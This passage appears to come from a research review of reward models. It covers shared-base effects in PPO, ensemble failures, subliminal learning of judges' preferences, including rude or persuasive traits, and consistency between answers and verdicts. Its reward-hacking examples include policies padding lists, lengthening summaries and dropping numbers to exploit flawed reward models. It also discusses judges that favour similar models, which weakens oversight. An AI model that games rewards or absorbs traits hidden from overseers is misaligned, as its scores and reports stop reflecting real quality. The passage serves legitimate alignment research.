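The main experiment used a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B as the policy and a strong public reward model in place of human judgement. Five reward models started from the same fine-tuned Pythia and differed only in the comparisons used to train them. Training only on comparisons between answers from other sources gave a reward variance of 0.314. Training only on comparisons between the policy's own answers gave a variance of 0.630 and raised accuracy on such answers from 58.7 to 66.0 per cent. Since all five reward models started from the same model as the policy, a shared starting point does not by itself make a reward model's scores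 separate the policy's answers well.

Razin and colleagues also squeezed the true reward's scores together without changing their order, which reduced the variance to 0.111. The squeezed reward was still perfectly accurate, but the policy learned more slowly from it than from less accurate ones. Even the unaltered true reward, with a variance of 0.256, did worse than a learned reward model in the first couple of passes through the data. Across the five learned reward models and the squeezed true reward, the correlation between variance and the rise in true reward after one pass was 0.83. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall as the policy exploited the learned models' errors.

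Variance in the scores would explain why the Llama-based reward models did well in best-of-16 selection and badly in PPO, because selection uses only the order of the scores while PPO also uses the distances between them. Confirming this would require measuring the variance that each of the 17 reward models produced for the Tulu policy. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap, which is slight evidence against this explanation because, at the penalized optimum, that reduction has the same effect as multiplying every score by about 1.5.

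In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The reward models also differed in size, training data and accuracy, so the result does not isolate the effect of the base model.

Another possible explanation, at least in part, is that reward models misjudge unfamiliar answers. Unfamiliar material did hurt performance in the PPO experiment. Tulu-based reward models trained only on the Skywork comparisons, whose prompts differed from those in PPO, raised the policy to just 57.0 and 58.5. But unfamiliarity can't fully explain the results of the Llama-based reward models, which had trained on the Tulu comparisons, including answers written by Tulu 3 8B SFT. They were also better than the reward models they were compared with at choosing among that model's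 answers to test questions.

The trouble could still have begun later, once PPO had changed how the policy wrote. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base higher. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight models and had each reward model rank them. Answers from Llama ranked higher with Llama-based reward models than with Qwen-based or Tulu-based ones, and the other two groups showed a similar bias. So a Llama-based reward model might have rewarded the policy for sounding like Llama 3.1 Instruct, which would raise its scores without improving its mathematics. Training curves could distinguish this from low variance. The policy's reward should hardly rise if variance was low, but should rise while the test results stay flat if the policy was imitating style.

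PPO's critic might also be responsible, because developers commonly initialize it from the reward model. If Malik and colleagues did so, the runs with a mismatched reward model also had a mismatched critic. Part of the base's effect on the policy's training would then have little to do with the goal that the rewards represent.

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *It Takes Two*, studied how well a reward model judges a policy that started from the same pretrained model. They built both from Llama 2 7B and trained them on StackExchange questions. They took two policies of different quality, had each answer 1,000 questions, and asked people which answer was better. Their best reward model disagreed with the people on about 40 per cent of the pairs, though the paper's summary gives the figure as 35 per cent. Agreement barely changed with model size, at 60.5 per cent with Llama 2 7B, 60.7 with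 the 13B version and 60.4 with the 70B version.

Agreement of 60 per cent is poor, since chance alone would give 50 per cent, but it may reflect the difficulty of the task more than any mismatch between the models. In the experiments by Santacroce and colleagues, reward models built on Llama 7B agreed with only about 64 per cent of held-out preferences on StackExchange data. Lu and colleagues also had no reward model with a different base for comparison, so they can't say whether a common base raised or lowered agreement. Their result does show that a reward model doesn't automatically understand the answers of a policy with the same pretraining.

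They went on to estimate, for each training question, how much damage the reward model's mistakes could do:

risk = Σ (policy's probability of an answer) × (size of the reward model's error on it)

The sum covers a sample of answers that the reward model misjudges. Removing the worst 20 per cent of questions by this measure improved the trained policies, by 4.5 per cent according to the paper's summary, while removing a random 20 per cent made no significant difference. The method worked best when GPT-4 wrote the misjudged answers, and worst when they were garbled answers designed to fool the reward model, which the policy was very unlikely to write. This fits the findings of Razin and colleagues, since in both papers a reward model's usefulness for training a policy depends on how it scores the answers that policy produces.

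Of these explanations, low variance best fits the contrast between selection and PPO, but none has been tested on the Tulu policy. They also limit what the experiment can show about inheritance, because each concerns how well the scores guide the policy, and none requires that related weights helped the policy learn the reward model's concepts better.

### The cost of a common base

Using the same base for the policy and the reward model may help training, but it also makes them more likely to have the same blind spots. The best evidence comes from work on ensembles, in which several reward models score each answer and the developers combine the scores. An ensemble protects against a mistake only if some of its reward models don't make it.

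Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much of this protection depends on pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. For each task, they then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons.

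The differences appeared when the reward models chose among new answers. Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of several answers and had the others score its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the first scored the chosen answer higher than those from other runs did, so reward models that shared a pretraining run were more likely to overrate the same answers. Given 16 answers, two reward models from different runs disagreed about which was best more than half the time. When the researchers used one reward model to train a policy, agreement about the policy's answers fell, and it ended up lower between reward models from different runs than between those from the same run.

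Ensembles of reward models did better when their members came from different pretraining runs. In one test, the researchers used the largest reward models to select summaries. The selected summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time with single reward models, 87.3 per cent with ensembles from one pretraining run, and 90 per cent with ensembles from five. The five runs used the same architecture and drew on the same body of text, so even a small difference in pretraining made the models' errors somewhat more independent.

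But all the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors, so combining their scores did not prevent them. About 8 per cent of the answers in the human comparisons contained lists, but after the policy was trained as a helpful assistant, roughly 50 per cent of its answers did. Its summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When it was trained to write factually consistent summaries, it left out numbers, presumably because a summary without figures has less to get wrong. Different pretraining does not protect against mistakes that come from the comparisons, or from the way all such networks extrapolate beyond them.

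*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. One of its judges, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, graded 38 models from six families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The result extends the earlier finding that judges favour their own text, and it resembles the bias that Malik and colleagues measured in reward models. Training a policy on such a judge's scores would reward it for resembling the judge, possibly in its mistakes too.

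Agreement between a policy and its reward model is stronger evidence that both have the intended goal when their errors are more independent. Suppose that each gives the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions about medicines. If their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong verdict for about 1 per cent of the questions, but if they make the same errors, they will do so for all 10 per cent.

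| Share of each model's errors made by both | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 50% | 90% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

As the errors become more alike, the two models agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In the last row it adds nothing, because either model alone is right 90 per cent of the time. A common base moves the pair down the table. With the disputed drug, a shared base that represents confidence much more strongly than correctness could lead the policy to name a definite dose and the reward model to score it highly, even though the dose is wrong.

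Reinforcement learning further weakens the evidence from agreement, whatever the bases, because it changes the policy until its answers score well, and answers that exploit a flaw in the reward model can score well too. Disagreement from a reward model with a different base is more informative because it shows that at least one of the two is mistaken, but the lists and overlong summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' study would not have produced such disagreement.

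The choice of outside evaluator therefore affects how much reward hacking is found. Eisenstein and colleagues checked their trained policies with two evaluators. One was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the reward models used to train the policies. The other, Google's PaLM 2 language model, had not been trained on those comparisons and detected more reward hacking.

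## Whether a judge's unstated preferences reach the policy

Reward models can have preferences that nobody meant to give them, such as the Llama-based models' leaning towards "Freedom" over "Love". A policy that writes those words can learn the leaning from the reward model's scores. It is less obvious that a policy could learn a preference from scores on unrelated answers. Preferences do pass through unrelated answers when one model imitates another, and a recent experiment tested whether scores alone are enough.

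### Preferring owls after reading numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on what remained. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. This effect is called subliminal learning. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that it also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and that it occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights.

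Cloud and colleagues also offered a theorem to explain why shared starting weights matter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarize it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

The idea behind the proof is short. Suppose the student has weights θ0 and the teacher has weights θ0 + δ, where δ is the small change that gave it the preference. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. If the student takes a small step to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by

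Δθ = η Jᵀ(Jδ)

where η is the step size. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

δ · Δθ = η |Jδ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the inputs are requests for numbers. If δ was a gradient step towards preferring owls, moving along it makes the student prefer owls more too. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix in place of the first J, so the expression is no longer a square and its step could point in any direction.

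The theorem gives a sufficient condition for transfer when changes are small. It doesn't show how far the student moves or rule out transfer without a shared start. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the kind the theorem covers, failed to transfer preferences in their experiments. They concluded that transfer in language models requires an optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with plain gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate.

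The theorem also doesn't cover training on rewards. Imitation trains a student on the difference between its output and the teacher's, and that difference contains Jδ. A policy trained on rewards gets only a score for each answer, and a judge can prefer owls even if δ doesn't affect its scores for lists of numbers.

### A judge with a favourite animal

Kim and Choi tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass its preferences to a policy. They used GRPO to train two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was the policy's own base model, which they had given a favourite animal through either a system prompt ("You love elephants") or fine-tuning. It scored each list by the log-probability it gave to the text. The policy never saw anything the judge wrote, and any list that contained either animal's name got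 the lowest score in its group.

Log-probability is an unusual reward, and it brings the experiment close to imitation. If fine-tuning changed the judge's weights by a small δ, its score for a list y is roughly

log π0(y) + δ · g(y)

where g(y) is the gradient of log π0(y). The second term carries the preference. By the earlier update formula, this term changes the policy's weights by η times the average of (δ · g)g, and the overlap of that change with δ is η times the average of (δ · g)², which is again a square. A version of the theorem's argument therefore holds for the first step, before GRPO rescales the scores. It wouldn't hold for a judge that gives marks out of ten, or for an ordinary reward model with its own scoring layer, so the experiment tested a kind of score that favours transfer.

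Even with this kind of score, the guarantee is weak. Kim and Choi computed how the first update would differ between two fine-tuned judges with different favourite animals. This difference was almost at right angles to the difference between the judges' weights (cosine about 0.002).

Reinforcement learning changes a policy's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the judge's preference for an animal. To isolate the effect of the judge's preference, Kim and Choi trained policies in pairs. Both policies in a pair started from the same weights and trained on the same prompts, but one was rewarded by a judge that preferred, say, sloths and the other by a judge that preferred lemurs. On 40 test sentences, they measured each policy's log-probability of naming sloths minus its log-probability of naming lemurs.

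In one set of eight pairs, this measure fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth judge and 0.77 with the lemur judge. Both groups of policies moved towards lemurs, but those with the sloth judge moved less. Kim and Choi define transfer as half the difference, or 0.09 in this set. Without the second run, the sloth judge would have appeared to teach a preference for lemurs.

They tested all 48 combinations of two policies, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They dropped two combinations in which the policy wrote too few valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, they found transfer in the judge's direction at a 5 per cent false-discovery rate, which means that about one in twenty such findings should be false. An eighteenth narrowly missed this threshold. A stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the combinations, leaves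 ten.

Transfer appeared in both policies, with both kinds of judge and both kinds of list. The lists did contain a hint in one of the 18 cells, a warbler–slug cell. There, 13 to 18 per cent of the early lists included words such as "squishy" and "slithery", and the judge that preferred slugs scored those lists higher. The other 17 results did not depend on that cell.

The effect was small. Transfer averaged 0.035 across the 18 cells, so the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the paired policies by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07. If one policy was twice as likely to name a sloth as a lemur, the other was 2.14 times as likely. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 of the cells, and the choice of animal moved with the judge in two of them. Both changes were less than one percentage point, and neither was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.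 These results come from a single preprint about models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights.

To find out which part of the reward transmitted the preference, Kim and Choi had both judges score every list. They split the score into the two judges' average and the part on which the judges differed. In two cells, they trained policies on the average alone. Transfer dropped from 0.073 to −0.034 in one and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other, and neither lower value was distinguishable from zero. The policies still moved about as far from their starting models as before.

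This shows that the paired measurement does not create the effect by itself. But the two policies in each pair had identical rewards in that test, so they could not have differed systematically. A more informative test replaced the eight scores in each group with fixed values that kept only their order. Transfer was about as large as before, at 0.060 and 0.095, so the order of the scores was enough to transfer the preference.

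### From the judge's scores to the policy's preferences

For a judge's preference to reach the policy, the judge's favourite animal must first affect the scores it gives to lists that don't mention the animal. Kim and Choi call this emission. They detect it by checking whether judges with different favourites disagree more than judges with the same favourite, and they found it in 45 of the 46 cells.

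With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with the animal's name. With numbers, each animal changed how strongly the judge preferred large ones. The change was unrelated to the animal's real size, and the Llama and Qwen judges ranked the animals differently.

The scores must also favour lists that move the policy's own preference. A list's effect on that preference is the overlap in the earlier update formula. If the otter judge favours lists with a positive overlap, its preference reaches the policy, but if it favours lists with a negative overlap, the policy moves away from otters. Kim and Choi define absorption as the correlation, across many lists, between the difference in the judges' scores and the list's effect on the policy's preference.

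In one set of experiments, Kim and Choi fine-tuned eight judges for each animal, varying only the random seed. Across 48 combinations of judges and animal pairs, absorption correlated with transfer at 0.65. For elephants and tigers, one seed gave an absorption of −0.41 and a transfer of −0.093, and another gave 0.42 and 0.092. The judges had learned the same preference from the same data but pushed the policy in opposite directions.

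Absorption predicts transfer much less well in individual cells. The cell with the highest absorption of the 46, at 0.421, had a transfer of only 0.007. When Kim and Choi used absorption to predict which cells would show transfer, they were right 57 per cent of the time, while always predicting no transfer would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This is partly because a list's effect on the policy's preference changes as the policy trains.

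### Judges built from other models

Absorption depended heavily on whether the judge and policy started from the same model. When a Qwen judge scored the Llama policy's lists, or a Llama judge scored the Qwen policy's, emission was as strong as before, but none of the 46 cells showed transfer. Kim and Choi also tried judges with 8 billion weights, one from each family, in eight cells that had shown transfer earlier. None of the 16 combinations showed transfer, even when the judge and policy belonged to the same family.

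When two judges preferred the same animal, that preference changed their scores for the lists in nearly unrelated ways. The correlation between the policy's own judge and any other was at most 0.12. Each judge tended to favour the lists that would have moved a policy built from its own model, which were mostly different from the lists that moved the policy in training. The main exception was the letters of the animals' names, which all the judges favoured, but they accounted for very little transfer.

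Individual cells failed to show transfer partly because the tests had little statistical power. Kim and Choi compared the other judges over eight pairs of runs per cell, whereas every cell that showed transfer with the original judges had at least 16. The average over all 46 cells, which is a fairer comparison, was 0.016 with the policy's own base model as judge and 0.002 with a judge from the other family, the second of which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 8B judges, the average fell from 0.041 to −0.007 with the same family and 0.012 with the other. Some drop was likely by chance alone, because these cells had been chosen for their earlier success.

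Blank and colleagues offer an explanation for why imitation, too, works poorly between different models. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activity, and that a student trained on the lists of numbers the prompted teacher writes learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher as it wrote its lists, the student no longer acquired the preference. The vector makes the model talk about cats, an effect that depends on meaning, but it also makes some numbers slightly more likely for reasons peculiar to that network. A copy of the same network can recover the vector from those numbers, but in a different network the vector for cats affects other numbers. In their test, a vector from OLMo, another open model, made OLMo worse at predicting lists that Qwen had written under a corresponding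 prompt.

Tang and colleagues nevertheless found transfer by imitation between models that did not share a start. They worked with small Pythia and OLMo models. Some of these had the same random weights before pretraining but saw their data in a different order or learned from different data. Such models have different weights after pretraining, so only the rows marked "same model" in the table have a shared start. The second column gives the proportion of students that became more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal, and the third gives the median gain among those students.

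| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
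| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The lower rows are well above chance, so imitation doesn't require a shared start, but a shared start made transfer much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that damaged the student's ability to predict ordinary text.

In another experiment, the student wrote continuations of ordinary text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In a comparison of models that varied in initial weights and pretraining data, pairs with the same initial weights had no consistent advantage.

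This seems to contradict Kim and Choi's result, since in both experiments the learner trained on its own text. However, the teacher in this experiment gave far more information than a judge does. It assigned a probability to "bear" at every position, even when the text had nothing to do with bears, and a single score for a list of numbers can't convey that. Tang and colleagues also trained students on only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded the names of animals. Transfer then fell sharply, and almost none remained when a Pythia model with 160 million weights taught one with 410 million. Much of the transfer between different models may therefore have come from the animal names.

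That explanation doesn't account for the results in the table, because those students saw only numbers. In Pythia, much of the signal was how often each number appeared. When teacher and student were the same model, lists that matched the teacher's number frequencies but were otherwise random preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer. How a preference transfers between different models through such lists is still unclear.

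Tang and colleagues also found that some models pass on preferences better than they acquire them. One example was a Pythia-160M checkpoint from 85,000 steps into pretraining, which passed a preference on to later checkpoints. A failed transfer can therefore result from a poor learner or from a mismatch between the models. A poor learner is unlikely to explain the failed transfer between Kim and Choi's two small models, because each had worked as both judge and policy when paired with a copy of itself.

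### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Animal preferences are easy to measure but harmless, so Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges prompted to love being rude, harsh or persuasive, paired respectively with judges prompted to love being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only nonsense words or numbers. There were 40 pairs of runs for each of the 12 combinations of two models, two kinds of list and three traits. The test sentences were about the policy's own manner, such as a description of its style for it to complete.

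The table gives the average transfer at the end of training, divided by its standard deviation across the pairs of runs. A dash means Kim and Choi detected no transfer, and a minus sign means the policy moved against its judge's preferences.

| Policy and type of list | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | – | – | – |
| Llama, numbers | – | – | +0.51 |
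| Qwen, invented words | – | +0.95 | +0.42 |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57 | +0.62 | −0.41 |

Four cells ended with transfer in the judge's direction and two with transfer against it. In the bottom-left cell, policies trained with the judge that preferred rudeness ended up less likely to describe themselves as rude than those trained with the judge that preferred politeness. In the same row, the judge that preferred persuasiveness first moved its policies towards persuasiveness, but by step 64 of 80 they had moved the other way. In the Qwen policies that wrote invented words, transfer from the judge that preferred rudeness was clear at step 32 but not at the end.

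A value of 0.95 is large compared with the variation between runs, but it doesn't mean the policy had become very harsh. In the three cells where the policy's preferred answer moved with the judge, it moved on at most 1 per cent of the test items. Kim and Choi calculated this from the probabilities of answers in which the policy described itself. They did not test whether it was ruder to users.

Kim and Choi suggest that developers could measure emission and absorption before training, to screen out judges likely to pass on unwanted traits. The three cells with the lowest absorption showed no transfer at any stage, and the other nine first moved in the direction that absorption predicted. But two of the six cells with transfer at the end had moved against the judge, and by then the correlation between absorption and transfer across the 12 cells was only 0.14. The cell with the highest absorption,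 0.41, had no detectable transfer at the end. Such a screen may indicate which way a policy will move first, but it poorly predicts where the policy will end up.

### Loving an animal or merely mentioning it

A policy may name otters more often without having acquired its judge's preference for them. Kim and Choi tested this by changing "You love" in the judge's prompt to "You hate". The judges' scores kept much the same pattern. For lists of numbers, each animal's effect on the scores under one prompt correlated with its effect under the other at 0.86 for the Llama policy and 0.75 for the Qwen policy.

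They then trained policies in six cells with judges prompted to love the animal, to hate it or merely to have "read about" it. Transfer appeared in five cells with the love prompt, three with the hate prompt and two with the neutral prompt. In one otter–beaver cell, transfer was 0.038 with love, 0.053 with hate and 0.002 with the neutral prompt, so policies moved towards the animal that their judge was supposed to hate. In a warbler–slug cell, the figures were 0.023, 0.002 and 0.021, so the neutral prompt produced almost as much transfer as love, while hate produced almost none. No single explanation fits both cells, but in each the judge's prompted attitude poorly predicted what the policy learned.

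A further test used judges whose prompts contained the same words in a different order, such as "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs" and "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs". Emission fell to a fifth or less of its earlier level. In two Llama cells with 24 pairs of runs each, average transfer was 0.018, which was borderline statistically significant. In a third cell, the Qwen policy barely changed.

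Kim and Choi also fine-tuned judges on comparisons that named both animals in the same words and reversed only the preference. These judges applied the preference correctly to new comparisons, but it did not reach the policy in three cells where the original judges had produced positive transfer. Transfer in those cells averaged −0.017. Much of the earlier transfer therefore probably came from associations with the animal's name. Kim and Choi caution that the two sets of fine-tuning data also differed in structure, so the wording may not be the only cause.

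In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with imitation. They trained student copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that processes text and images, on lists of numbers from teachers that loved or hated something. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42 per cent of answers and students of the cat-hating teacher in 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, while the third named one in 60 per cent of its answers.

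The result depended on the subject. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of one that hated it. For owls, the figures were 9 per cent and zero. In these cases the students' answers reflected the teacher's attitude, although even students of the teachers that hated owls or crimson gave the hated subject a higher probability than the original model did.

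The students' altered representations also affected pictures when Amjith and colleagues used the cat students to process prompts for an otherwise unchanged image generator. On prompts about a loved animal, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 16.5 percentage points with students of the cat-loving teacher and by 7.8 points with students of the cat-hating one. On prompts about a hated animal, the increases were 25.2 and 15.1 points. The students had mostly learned to bring up cats rather than to share their teachers' attitudes. If they had acquired those attitudes, the cat-loving teacher's students should have produced more cats than the cat-hating teacher's students on the first set of prompts and fewer on the second.

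The subject of a preference can even change between teacher and student. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how a teacher's preference for one colour, city or animal affected the student's probability of naming each of 30 candidates. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". In 75 per cent of their evaluations, something other than the teacher's favourite gained the most. Chance alone would produce that outcome 97 per cent of the time, so the students did learn something specific. But they often learned a related concept better than the teacher's favourite, even though teacher and student were copies of the same model.

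## Whether a model that recognises the goal pursues it

In Kim and Choi's experiments, the judge and policy began as copies of one model, yet the policy rarely adopted the judge's attitude to an animal. The two are even more closely linked when the same weights do both jobs. If a shared backbone were enough to make choices match judgements, such a model would never give an answer it would reject. Researchers can test this by asking a model for an answer and then asking it whether that answer is right.

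### One model asked twice

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's answers agree with its judgments of them. They call the model a generator when it answers and a validator when it judges.

Some randomness was added to the tests because a model that approved everything would otherwise look perfectly consistent. On three tasks, the model was asked at random for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the answer and later verdict counted as consistent if the verdict matched the request. On the other three, the model chose between two options in random order. Guessing gives 50 per cent on all six tasks.

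The tasks were sums with numbers of up to five digits, puzzles that require changing one number so that an equation reaches a new total, trivia questions, rewriting a sentence in a given style, giving harmless replies to harmful questions, and writing in an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 79.1 per cent and the open model Alpaca-30B 59.9 per cent. The GPT averages exclude the harmful questions, which those models answered with stock refusals.

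The persona task comes closest to a conflict between recognising a goal and pursuing it. In one example, the model is told to describe the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. It praises the right to bear arms, and when asked which persona probably wrote the text, it picks the gun-rights advocate. Alpaca-30B judged the persona correctly 82 per cent of the time but wrote in the assigned persona only 42 per cent. GPT-4's consistency on this task was 52 per cent, barely above chance.

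Most of the other disagreement needs no such explanation. Suppose a model answers correctly 86 per cent of the time, judges correctly 86 per cent of the time, and makes the two kinds of error independently. It is consistent when it gets both right or both wrong:

0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76

That is GPT-4's average, and ordinary mistakes alone produce it. A low consistency score shows that judgements and answers rely on partly different computations, but not that the model prefers something other than what it judges to be right.

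### Training answers and judgements to agree

One reply is that developers can remove the disagreement between a model's answers and its verdicts by training. Li and colleagues collected answers and verdicts from Alpaca-30B, kept the pairs that agreed, and fine-tuned the model on both halves of each pair. They then repeated the process with the improved model, using no human labels. In the table, Alpaca-30B reasons in writing on the first two tasks, which raises its starting average to 65.1 per cent.

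| Task | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B | Alpaca-30B after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 75.6% | 62.9% | 96.5% |
| Equation puzzles | 62.0% | 71.2% | 97.0% |
| Assigned persona | 52.0% | 49.0% | 98.0% |
| Trivia | 95.3% | 79.9% | 96.4% |
| Style | 94.3% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| Harmful questions | – | 51.6% | 82.8% |

The average rose to 94.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, gave no improvement. Consistency also rose on styles that were not in the training data, from 66 to 87 per cent.

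Consistency and accuracy rose together only at first. After one round, the share of equation puzzles the model solved had risen from 44 to 63 per cent. After three rounds it had fallen to 47.5 per cent, although consistency had reached 97 per cent. The validator's question may be part of the reason, because it covered only the arithmetic and not the puzzle's requirement to change just one number, so a model could pass validation and still fail the puzzle. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency rose on both tasks tested, but its rewritten sentences got slightly worse.

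This way of measuring consistency also covers only the answers a model happens to give. A judge used in training has to score unlikely answers too. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compared the two roles over a whole set of candidate answers, using

generator score = log(p / (1 − p))

validator score = log(P(yes) / P(no))

where p is the probability of the answer's first token, and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of each verdict when the model is asked whether the answer is right. If the roles agree, answers with a high generator score should also have a high validator score. In Gemma-2-2B they sometimes didn't. The model's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet it answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

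For naming an object's category, the correlation was 0.76 across right and wrong answers together, in large part because both roles can tell right answers from wrong ones. Among right answers alone, it was 0.55 for that task, 0.19 for trivia questions and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage. So when the model finds one correct answer much more natural than another, its verdicts often don't reflect the difference.

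RankAlign, the training method the paper is named after, takes pairs of answers and makes the model more confident in saying yes to the one the generator gives a higher probability. Its loss has the same form as the loss used to train reward models on human comparisons. RankAlign raised the correlation by an average of 0.318 across models and tasks. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose to 0.94 on object categories and to 0.57 on correct answers to trivia questions.

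This makes the judge follow the answers, whereas reinforcement learning has to do the opposite. Rodriguez and colleagues also tried training the answers to follow the judgements, but that worked less well. The trivia correlation reached only 0.30, and the correlation on a synonym-choice task fell from 0.58 to 0.47. They suspect that a model's answer probabilities, which come largely from pretraining, are better calibrated than its verdicts. If so, a policy that followed its own judge more closely would sometimes get worse.

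Training in either direction could also damage what the model knew. A standard measure of how highly Gemma-2-2B ranked the correct trivia answer fell from 52.8 to 9.6 after its judgements were trained to match its answers, and to 17.0 after its answers were trained to match its judgements. The Llama models lost little accuracy on trivia from the first kind of training. The agreement between judgements and answers also did not always transfer to other tasks. Training Gemma-2-2B on trivia lowered the correlation between the two on object categories by 0.20, although training on object categories raised the correlation on trivia by about the same amount.

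Training can therefore make a model more consistent, at least on short questions and in fairly small models. But because the training rewards agreement, a model can also succeed by changing its verdicts rather than its answers. In the medicines case, a policy that names a dose for the disputed drug would become perfectly consistent if it started to judge that dose correct. A policy rewarded by its own judgements runs the same risk.

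### Whether judging is easier than answering

Another reply to the disagreement is that recognising a good answer takes less skill than writing one. Someone who can tell that a translation is clumsy may not be able to improve it, but that doesn't mean they wanted a clumsy one.

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ability to answer questions with their ability to judge answers, using 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems written by specialists. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20 per cent correctly, but it judged other models' answers correctly 65 per cent of the time. Accuracy at judging also rose faster than accuracy at answering from weaker models to stronger ones.

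The 65 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the answers were wrong. In a more detailed comparison, the published rates imply that only about 13 per cent of the answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right about 87 per cent of the time. A judge's approval rates for right and wrong answers are more useful. The figures below are derived from the published rates, for judges that were simply asked to assess the answer.

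| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3 | 78% | 45% | 21% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's approval gave almost no information about whether an answer was right. An approval from o3 raised the chance that an answer was right from 13 to 21 per cent. The strictest procedure combined repeated checks by two models, and 40 per cent of the answers it approved were right, but it rejected three-quarters of the right answers. Nie and colleagues then applied a chain of checks by o3 to 500 unanswered questions from internet forums. At least one model's answer passed on 144 of them. Human reviewers checked 91 of these and accepted answers to ten.

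Judging and answering are also partly separate skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more exam questions correctly than o3, but o3 was the better judge when both used a single prompt. But models overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same developer, so the errors they make when judging overlap with those they make when answering. More elaborate checking with o3 removed most of this bias.

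Lack of skill is thus a good explanation of why a model might reject its own answer to a hard question, but a weaker explanation of the persona results. After one round of training on its own consistent outputs, Alpaca-30B wrote in the assigned persona 78 per cent of the time, up from 42. The model could already write everything in those outputs. By the test introduced earlier, in which a little tuning brings out what a policy already has, the model had the ability before this training but mostly didn't use it.

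### Looking for the feedback inside the policy

A model's verdicts are answers to a prompt and may misrepresent what it learned in training. Researchers can instead examine its internal activity. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried to infer what feedback a trained policy had learned to expect and to compare this with the feedback it had received.

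For their most detailed test, they needed a reward they knew exactly, so they used VADER, a dictionary in which people have rated words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). A text's reward was the sum of its words' ratings, divided by five and kept between −10 and 10. They used PPO to train three small language models, with 70 to 160 million weights, to continue film reviews.

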